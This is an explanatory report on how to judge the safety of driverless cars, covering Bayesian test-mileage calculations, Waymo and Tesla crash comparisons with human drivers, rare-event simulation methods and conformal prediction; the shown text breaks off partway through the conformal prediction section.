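The method is conservative about everything the assessor doesn't specify, but it takes the 90% as given. If the evidence justified only 10%, 69 million miles without a death would leave the assessor with 19% confidence in the claim instead of 95%. The shorter test is also much worse at detecting dangerous cars. Cars twice as deadly as human drivers would have a 22% chance of passing it, compared with about 0.25% for the 275-million-mile test.

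A 90% prior is hard to justify from past experience. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor relying only on the developer's record would need eight earlier products that had all met the same goal. Showing that one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues hope to base the prior instead on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, but they acknowledge that supporting such strong beliefs needs more research. Even a perfect emergency stop would not help if the sensors failed to detect the danger.

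If a death occurs during the test, the method can also require far more miles than the ordinary calculation. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the Poisson bound. The increase is so large because the 90% statement allows for cars much safer than the goal. The lowest possible rate in the example is one death in a quadrillion miles, and a death would be almost conclusive evidence against a car that safe. If the assessor could justify a lowest rate of one death in 100 billion miles, the requirement would fall to about 710 million miles. With no deaths, the choice of lowest rate hardly affects the requirement.

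*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to shorten road testing, finds that using Bayesian statistics justifies less test driving only when there is good evidence for the prior.

Poor records can also undermine the method. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that monitors a car's planned movements and intervenes when they look dangerous. Such a monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. They found that if the log records only that a failure occurred, not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data conservatively.

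### What the calculations assume

Both the rule of three and the basic form of conservative Bayesian inference assume that the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, the system does not change, and the test roads are representative of the roads it will later drive on. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real driving.

Failure rates vary with conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) point out in *CUBICS* that a system that relies on cameras is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. The bound can still hold for the average rate if future driving includes the same share of rain, but it may reveal little about the rate in rain. If 5% of the company's 275 million failure-free miles were driven in rain, that would be about 14 million miles, and the bound on the death rate in rain would be 20 times the average human rate. Herd and colleagues propose dividing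 the operating domain into situations and estimating the rate separately for each, which makes such gaps in the evidence visible.

Failures may also come in clusters. Every car in a fleet usually runs the same software, so an unfamiliar type of road sign could cause several crashes in one day. If failures arrive in groups of ten on average, the same failure rate produces a tenth as many separate events, and long periods without failures become much more likely. The company would then need ten times as many failure-free miles to support the same bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may depend on one another, and finds that failures in a row require more additional testing than the same number spread out.

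The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, but software updates change it. Most updates are meant to make the car safer, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that a faulty repair can increase the failure rate by any amount. A strict assessor would restart the count of miles after every update, so a company that updates monthly would have very few miles for its current version. Counting all the old miles in full assumes that no update made the car worse. Some methods carry part of the confidence from one version to the next, but they need evidence about how the versions differ.

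Driving conditions during testing may not represent those in later service, even if the cars stay in the same city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has driven without failure in one season and must now drive in another. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine the earlier record with new miles, which reduces the new driving required but does not eliminate it.

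Test cars often also have a trained operator ready to take over, an advantage that the cars entering service will not have. A crash that the operator prevents is not counted, so a clean record reflects the performance of the car and operator together. Analysts can try to work out what the car would have done alone, but counting takeovers is a poor substitute for counting crashes. Zhao and colleagues note that operators sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. Operators may also pay less attention as the software improves, so takeovers become rarer partly because operators notice fewer problems.

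## Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so analysts can compare a fleet with human drivers on injuries much sooner. Waymo publishes such a comparison every quarter. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

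Crash rates can be calculated from just the crashes and miles of each group, but it is hard to make the two crash counts comparable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own attempt in July 2026, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes each step.

### Counting the same kind of crash

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report to the police only crashes that injure someone or cause damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those.

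Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports from all companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, but they ignored damage to expensive sensors that ordinary cars lack. They kept 159 incidents, half of them marked "maybe". Waymo cars without a driver were involved in 64 of the 159.

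This last filter reverses the result. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents and had driven 49.96 million miles, or 7.4 incidents per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so without the filter Waymo looks 83% worse. The filter leaves 64 crashes, which lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million miles and makes it look 68% better.

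The filter depends on judgement, but only large errors would change the conclusion. Waymo would match the human rate only if 139 of its 308 rejected incidents belonged in the count. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the rejected incidents across all companies. Adding back that share of Waymo's rejected incidents would raise its count to about 113, and its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

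Analysts also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's record is like a single driver's because it covers only the company's own miles. Waymo puts the 2022 American rates at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would seem 32% worse than human drivers compared with the first figure and 24% better compared with the second.

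Both counts include crashes regardless of fault. According to Waymo, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian in July 2026, swerved across the road and hit a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). This counts as a Waymo crash, and leaving it out would be unfair unless the analyst also removed every crash in which a human driver was not at fault.

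### Matching places and adding unreported crashes

Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets it serves, but 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet with three per million would have a crash rate 55% lower than human drivers in San Francisco and 54% higher than those in Phoenix. Waymo therefore compares its cars with passenger vehicles in the same counties and leaves out freeways. To adjust for where its cars drive within each city, it divides the city into small cells, calculates the human crash rate in each, and gives the most weight to the cells where its cars drive most. This tends to raise the benchmark rate, because human drivers crash more often in dense districts.

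Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other places that Waymo did not serve. They put the human injury crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate for human drivers. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, and most of the rest probably comes from the difference in the areas covered. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than either estimate, but a fleet with two injury crashes per million miles would be safer than human drivers only by Waymo's estimate.

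NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without the correction, its overall human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and its own rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. A fleet with three injury crashes per million miles would go from 20% below the benchmark to 17% above it. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may vary between cities. Teoh and colleagues needed no such correction, because their question excluded incidents that people tend not to report.

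### The results and their uncertainty

Even a perfectly matched count is partly luck. The rough 95% interval for 64 crashes is

64 ± 1.96 × √64 = 48 to 80 crashes.

The exact Poisson interval is slightly asymmetric, from 49.3 to 81.7 crashes. Dividing by 49.96 million miles gives 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. The human rate is based on about 900,000 crashes and adds almost no uncertainty, so Waymo's rate was between 60% and 76% lower than the human rate.

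The city results are less certain. The table shows them alongside Waymo's later figures for injury crashes. All rates are per million miles, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rates.

| City | All police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues): Waymo / human | Difference (95% interval) | Injury crashes to June 2026 (Waymo): Waymo / human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
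| Phoenix | 1.10 / 4.63 | 76% lower (66% to 84% lower) | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 / 2.40 | 35% lower (4% to 58% lower) | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 / 4.01 | 71% lower (37% to 89% lower) | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 / 3.48 | 4% higher (87% lower to 274% higher) | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% lower |

The Austin result rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo would have been 48% better than human drivers there, and with one more, 55% worse. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city. The two analyses also differ in San Francisco, even though Waymo has driven plenty of miles there, partly because they count different crashes. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues also found a large reduction in San Francisco, of 76%. Across all four cities they found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's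 82%, even though they used different methods.

Estimates for serious-injury crashes have much wider intervals. In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues found a statistically significant reduction in these crashes over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. At the human benchmark rate Waymo currently uses, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been in two, the 95% interval would have run from 39% to 98% fewer. The paper's estimates for more common crashes were more precise. For example, the rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

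Waymo's figures to June 2026 imply three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. That is a reduction of 95%, with an interval of roughly 85% to 99%. However, Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on what drivers tell the police. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims, in which someone else seeks payment for a crash. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A second study, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo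 took part in both studies, so neither is independent.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven far enough for one. Public sources point to at least two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars before July 2026. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, killing a 27-year-old man, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robot incidents. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

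In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. Two is a third as many, but a fleet with the human rate would still have a 6% chance of having two or fewer. The 95% bound for two failures is

6.30 ÷ 271.3 million = 2.3 per 100 million miles,

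just above the human rate. At the pace of spring 2026, another three months without a fatal crash would bring it down to about 2.0. If there was a third death that these sources missed, the bound would already be 2.9.

The comparison also depends on the benchmark. The national figure of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles counts people rather than vehicles and includes freeways. At that rate, we would expect only three deaths, instead of six fatal crashes. An analyst could also count only crashes in which the Waymo ran into someone. No fatal crash of that kind is known, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the matching human rate would also be below 2.2, and nobody has published it for these streets.

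### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla's driverless robotaxis covered 558,000 miles in their best week up to mid-October 2026, while Waymo's averaged 3.9 million a week that spring (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo, but Waymo still drives 7x*). DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026) summarises Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, which gives a total of 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October. Tesla reports no injuries or airbag deployments, and estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance.

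If both figures are right, this is strong evidence, because cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of avoiding all nine. But the count is disputed. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, tallied the reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA up to September. The reports list 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles, including one that put someone in hospital. Tesla may have left some crashes out of its safety report, perhaps those in which a remote operator was driving.

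Tesla's 24 crashes amount to 12 per million miles, three times the human rate of police-reported crashes. But nobody has filtered them as Teoh and colleagues filtered Waymo's. If the same 17% remained after filtering, Tesla's rate would be about two per million miles, half the human rate. More than 17% would probably remain, because NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds in June 2025, so the filtered rate could be higher or lower than the human rate.

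Tesla's 3.1 million miles provide almost no information about the risk of death. Human drivers would have had about 0.07 fatal crashes over that distance, so a record without one is unsurprising. The rule of three gives an upper bound on Tesla's fatal crash rate of 44 times the human rate.

Crashes and miles also have to come from the same kind of driving. In July Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that government documents had listed at least 17 incidents by May. Motorhead's tally suggests that most of those happened with a safety monitor aboard, so they should be counted against supervised miles. On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but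 Kothari could not establish in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* whether the total included supervised miles.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies its own mileage figures, which no federal rule requires, and even the IIHS study relies on them. Overstated mileage would make Waymo's crash rate look too low, but Waymo would have to overstate it more than fivefold to account for the entire 82% reduction in injury crashes. The law requires Waymo to report crashes, and the company publishes the list of cases so that others can repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues want mandatory mileage reports by month and place, which would also allow others to assess Waymo's competitors.

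Waymo's figures also pool many versions of its software. About 100 million of its miles date from the first half of 2026, so the total reflects recent versions more than old ones, but the average could still hide a bad update. Waymo replies that dividing the record would make each part less precise. That was a good reason when the fleet was small. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the fleet drove 50.7 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes. If Waymo's cars had 34, in line with their average rate, the uncertainty interval for the reduction would be 75% to 88%. Quarterly results could therefore reveal a large increase in the rate of injury crashes, though not of serious ones.

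Both analyses also leave out freeways, from which California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026, and none of the cities has much snow. The benchmarks don't adjust for time of day. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the comparison is biased against robotaxis. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo has found no public data that would allow a comparison with taxis.

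Robotaxis also drive many miles empty. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which makes injury crashes rarer even if the driving is no better. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Empty trips also raise the risk per passenger mile. If half the miles were empty, Waymo's injury crash rate per mile with a passenger would double to 1.34, still 64% below the human benchmark.

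Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations, so the safety record covers the cars and staff together. That is the right thing to measure because passengers get the same combination. The result might not carry over if Waymo assigned many more cars to each staff member, or if cars across a city lost their connection to staff.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the range of uncertainty just includes no difference. That bears on some critics' suspicion that cautious robotaxis cause crashes by stopping where other drivers don't expect it. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Human drivers get hit from behind too, so this count alone can't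 show whether it happens to Waymo's cars more often.

A badly placed stop can also cause a crash that the comparison misses. In October 2025, a Waymo not cleared for freeways took a wrong route onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison counts only crashes involving contact with its vehicles, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles.

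Other harms involve no crash. A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Federal crash reports rarely include such delays and omit near misses, in which a pedestrian jumps clear or another driver brakes in time. Cities could log blocked emergency vehicles, but they would also need to know how often human drivers block them.

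## Estimating rare failures in simulation

Even 271 million driverless miles are too few to establish how often Waymo's cars kill someone, and a company that has not launched yet has no such record. Engineers can simulate as many miles as their computing budget allows without endangering anyone. But in simulated ordinary traffic, rare failures take about as many miles to appear as they do on the road, so engineers can find them sooner only by changing which situations they simulate.

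### The cost of plain simulation

In plain simulation, also known as the Monte Carlo method, engineers draw situations at random with the frequencies they have in real traffic, run the driving software in each one and count the failures. If the true failure probability is P, the typical relative error after N runs is

√((1 − P) ÷ (NP)).

When P is small, getting this error down to a fraction ε therefore takes about

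N ≈ 1 ÷ (Pε²)

runs. For a one-in-a-million failure and an error of 10%, that is 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.01) = 100 million runs, of which about 100 end in failure. A 95% interval extending only 10% either side would take 384 million.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a driverless truck, and each plain run took about 47 seconds. Running 100 million of these would occupy one machine for 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the cloud price they quote. A large company could spread the work over thousands of machines, but would have to repeat it for every software version. Testing for a failure ten times rarer would cost ten times as much.

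### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let x be a complete situation, including the road, the weather and everything the other drivers do. Let p(x) be its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. The engineers then:

1. choose a q that makes failures common;
2. draw n situations from q and run the software in each;
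3. give every failure the weight p(x)/q(x), and every success zero;
4. add up the weights and divide by n.

As a formula, the estimate is

P ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robotaxi crashes only when another car cuts in sharply at close range, and then in 1% of cases. In real traffic, such cut-ins happen on 1 trip in 10,000, so the crash probability is one in a million per trip. The engineers simulate 20,000 trips and put a sharp cut-in into half of them, which produces about 100 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, they give each crash a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000, or one in a million. Its typical error is 10%, the same as with 100 million ordinary simulated trips.

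#### A badly chosen q

Suppose the robotaxi also has a weakness that nobody knows about. When low sun shines into its cameras, it hits half the stopped lorries it meets. It meets a stopped lorry in low sun on 1 trip in 100,000, which adds five crashes per million trips, for a true total of six. When the engineers made cut-ins common in the simulation, they happened to make low sun rare, so this situation appears on only 1 simulated trip in a million.

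The 20,000 runs then have a 99% chance of including no crash with the lorry. In that case, the engineers will report one crash per million trips, give or take 10%, when the true figure is six per million. If one such crash does occur, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 500 per million. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated studies would be correct, but almost any single study would be wrong. If q left out the lorry altogether, the average would be wrong too.

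*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds that hold for a limited number of runs. Such bounds usually depend on the largest possible weight, so they are useful for detecting when large weights could make an estimate unreliable. In the example, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this type, would show only that the robotaxi crashes on fewer than about 9% of trips.

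Weights are also harder to control in long simulations. If another driver makes a decision every tenth of a second for ten seconds, the weight is a product of 100 ratios. If each ratio is 1.1, the product is nearly 14,000.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. The engineers need a measure of danger, such as the time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if they kept moving as they are. Suppose 1 trip in 10 falls below some first threshold, 1 in 10 of those falls below a lower one, and so on, until the sixth step is a crash. The crash probability is then

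0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

The engineers might start with 5,400 ordinary trips and keep the 540 most dangerous. They copy these until they have 5,400 again and make small random changes to each copy, such as a slightly later lane change. They reject changes that make a trip safer than the least dangerous of the 540, and accept the others in a way that preserves the frequencies of real traffic. Then they keep the most dangerous tenth of the new set and repeat the process until the trips end in crashes. Six rounds take 32,400 runs and give a typical error of 10%. A failure ten times rarer would need a seventh round and about 44,000 runs in total for the same precision, while plain simulation would need a billion.

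These totals assume that the copies are independent. In practice copies resemble their originals, so each needs several rounds of changes, and every round requires another simulation. Splitting can also miss a failure entirely. If most of the trips that survive the first round involve cut-ins, so will their copies, and the stopped lorry in low sun may never appear.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. They counted any time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure, and estimated about one failure in 10,000 ten-second simulations, or one per 1,250 miles. For the rarest events, splitting had up to ten times less variance than plain simulation with the same number of runs. For events more common than about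 1 in 1,000, plain simulation did better. The reference value for the comparison was rather uncertain, because it came from 160,000 plain runs, which would contain only about 16 failures.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, reports that companies already use similar methods but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling to handle many variables and separate types of failure. Its numerical examples cover probabilities down to 1 in 100,000, which is about a hundred times the chance of a fatal crash on a ten-mile trip.

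### Searching for failures without estimating their rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure. To find likely failures, engineers can use adaptive stress testing, in which they train a second program to disturb a simulated car's surroundings or sensors until the car crashes. They reward the program for choosing probable disturbances and penalise it when a trip ends safely, so it learns to cause crashes through fairly plausible disturbances.

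Warner and colleagues tried this on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck made by Torc Robotics. In the simulated scenario, a car cut in front of the truck while the program distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 simulations with random errors, but it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs when the trained program chose the errors.

The 94.6% measures how well the program learned to cause crashes, and is not directly related to the truck's crash rate. By the rule of three, the plain runs show with 95% confidence that the truck crashes in fewer than 0.15% of such cut-ins, provided that the simulated position errors are realistic. Warner and colleagues assumed a bell curve for these errors instead of measuring them on real sensors. The curve was meant to represent the worst performance that a safety specification would allow, with a typical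 error of 2 metres along the road at a distance of 50 metres.

Adaptive stress testing also tends to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. Another method trains a type of model used for image generation to produce dangerous sensor errors. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more probable than those found by adaptive stress testing. In four of the nine, the vehicle eventually reached a point where braking could no longer prevent the crash. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner, which gives engineers something specific to fix, though nobody knows how often such failures would happen on the road.

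### Experiments on driverless cars

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of importance sampling on complete driving software in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated a stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other vehicles, whose behaviour they modelled from recordings of real traffic. To find a good q, they used the cross-entropy method, repeatedly simulating a batch of situations, picking out the most dangerous 1% and shifting q towards them. Under the resulting q, the other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

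This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, but the gain in precision was smaller. For one of the rarest events, 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 9, compared with 14 for the same number of plain runs. Learning q had taken another 500,000 runs. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error would have been about 5. Learning q is worthwhile only if the failure is much rarer or if engineers can reuse q for later versions of the software.

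Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved far larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). At the rare dangerous moments in their simulated traffic, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. Everything else follows ordinary driving behaviour, so nearly all the ratios in the weight equal exactly 1 and their product stays within a manageable range.

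The network learned by trial and error, but crashes were so rare that it learned nothing from most of its training data. The researchers therefore deleted the uneventful moments, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one comparison. A network trained on all the data failed to learn.

They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan. The car drove on an empty track while its software received data about simulated vehicles as if they were around the car. The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

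| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

Reaching this precision takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic, which is why it requires millions of tests. The highway simulation is the best evidence that the shortcut works, because the researchers also ran 234 million simulations of ordinary traffic and found matching rates for each type and severity of crash. The figures of 25 million and 21 million are calculations, because nobody could run the same check with a real car.

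In one version of the training, the researchers collected data with the same q they were trying to improve, and the resulting q underestimated the crash rate. They could tell because they knew the correct rate from plain simulation, which a company testing a very safe car would not have for comparison.

#### A third-party test

In October 2026 several of the same researchers proposed a test that an outside body could run without inspecting a company's software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* and, in *Part II*, apply it to Autoware on a simulated city course. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated a crash rate of one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

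They also found a fault that a fixed catalogue of scenarios would probably have missed. When another car edged into a roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault.

However, rare-event methods are hardly necessary for a system that crashes every 332 miles, since plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The test has not yet been shown to work on cars as safe as Waymo's, and the way it selects manoeuvres could make that harder. Liu and colleagues decide which manoeuvres to make more common by estimating how likely each would be to cause a crash if a human were driving instead of the software. The simulator therefore concentrates on situations that are dangerous for people. Software may fail in situations that people find easy, and the method has no particular tendency to make those more common.

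Outside driving, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics to estimate how often AI agents produce rare outputs.

### Learned world models

Traffic models simulate how vehicles move, but testing a car's perception also requires realistic camera images and laser scans. Some simulators reconstruct these from recorded drives. NVIDIA (2026) argues that such reconstructions are limited by the original recordings and work poorly for new scenes. Its OmniDreams system instead generates sensor data during the simulated drive, in response to the car's actions. Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, to produce both camera and laser data. Waymo gives a tornado and an encounter with an elephant as examples of what the model can simulate. A company spokeswoman told TTNews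 that the model lets Waymo explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet".

World models are well suited to finding failures, because engineers can watch a generated scene and judge whether the car's mistake matters. Estimating a failure rate is harder. Engineers would need to know p(x), the frequency with which a scene such as an elephant on the road really occurs, and they cannot learn this from a model's ability to generate the scene. They would also need the simulated laser reflections and the animal's movements to be accurate, and the fleet's recordings cannot confirm either if the fleet has never encountered an elephant. Waymo can check a generated rainy junction against thousands of real ones, but it has less need to generate scenes that it has already recorded so often.

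### Checking the simulator against the road

Every method in this section estimates the failure rate in the simulator. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic graphics or unrealistic human behaviour. Their simulator had no radar, which many cars with OpenPilot use, so some of the crashes they found might not happen on the road. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of the surrounding vehicles, so their crash rate excludes every crash caused by failing to detect something.

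Engineers usually validate a traffic model by comparing its speeds, gaps, lane changes and hard braking with recordings of real drivers. Crashes are too rare in such recordings, so Liu and colleagues added human error to their model. They gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, then adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled official statistics. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This match is limited evidence of realism because the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics. It also doesn't show that simulated crashes have the same causes as real ones, which matters because a robotaxi might avoid a distracted driver more easily than an aggressive one. The review *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that some studies report failure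 rates without any evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

Small errors in a traffic model can become large ones in the tail, the rare extremes of a distribution. Suppose a robotaxi crashes only when the car ahead brakes harder than a certain limit, and that braking force in the model follows a bell curve on which this happens once in a million braking events. If the standard deviation of real braking force is 10% larger than in the model, the true crash rate is nearly eight times higher. The two curves still look much alike in everyday driving. In the model, 16% of braking events are more than one standard deviation harder than average, while 18% of real events would exceed that same threshold.

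With enough recordings, engineers would notice that difference, but they could easily miss a separate group of extreme events. Suppose one braking event in 100,000 comes from a driver who stamps on the brakes for no visible reason, and the model contains no such drivers. The true crash rate is then 11 per million instead of one. A set of 10,000 recorded braking events would have a 90% chance of containing none of these drivers, in which case the model would pass the comparison. Running more simulations would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

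Importance sampling lets engineers examine this uncertainty without running new simulations. They can recalculate the weights on their existing runs with a different p, for instance one in which sharp braking is twice as common. If the estimated failure rate changes tenfold under assumptions that all fit the recordings, they should report the whole range. Reweighting works only for situations that the original q sampled often enough.

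A company with a large fleet can also compare the simulator's predictions with what happens on the road. Waymo's record implies about 180 injury crashes, enough to check a predicted injury crash rate to within about 15%. It implies only three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, too few to check a simulated death rate as closely. Relying on that rate would therefore mean assuming that the simulator is as accurate for the worst crashes as for ordinary ones.

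## Using conformal prediction to bound errors

A crash count leaves out what a car does on trips that end safely. On those trips, a robotaxi repeatedly predicts where nearby pedestrians will walk, and moments later it can measure how wrong it was. Conformal prediction uses these past errors to bound the next one. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Engineers can apply it to any predictor, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

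### The procedure and its proof

Suppose engineers have trained a program to predict a pedestrian's position one second ahead. In the most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, they then:

1. hold out n recorded cases that the program did not see in training;
2. score each case by the distance between the predicted and the actual position;
3. sort the scores from smallest to largest;
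4. choose a tolerable error probability, a, and take the score of rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up;
5. use that score as the bound for the next case.

With 99 held-out pedestrians and an α of 5%, the rank is (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the car draws a circle of that radius around the predicted position and plans a path that stays outside it. The next pedestrian will be inside the circle with a probability of at least 95%.

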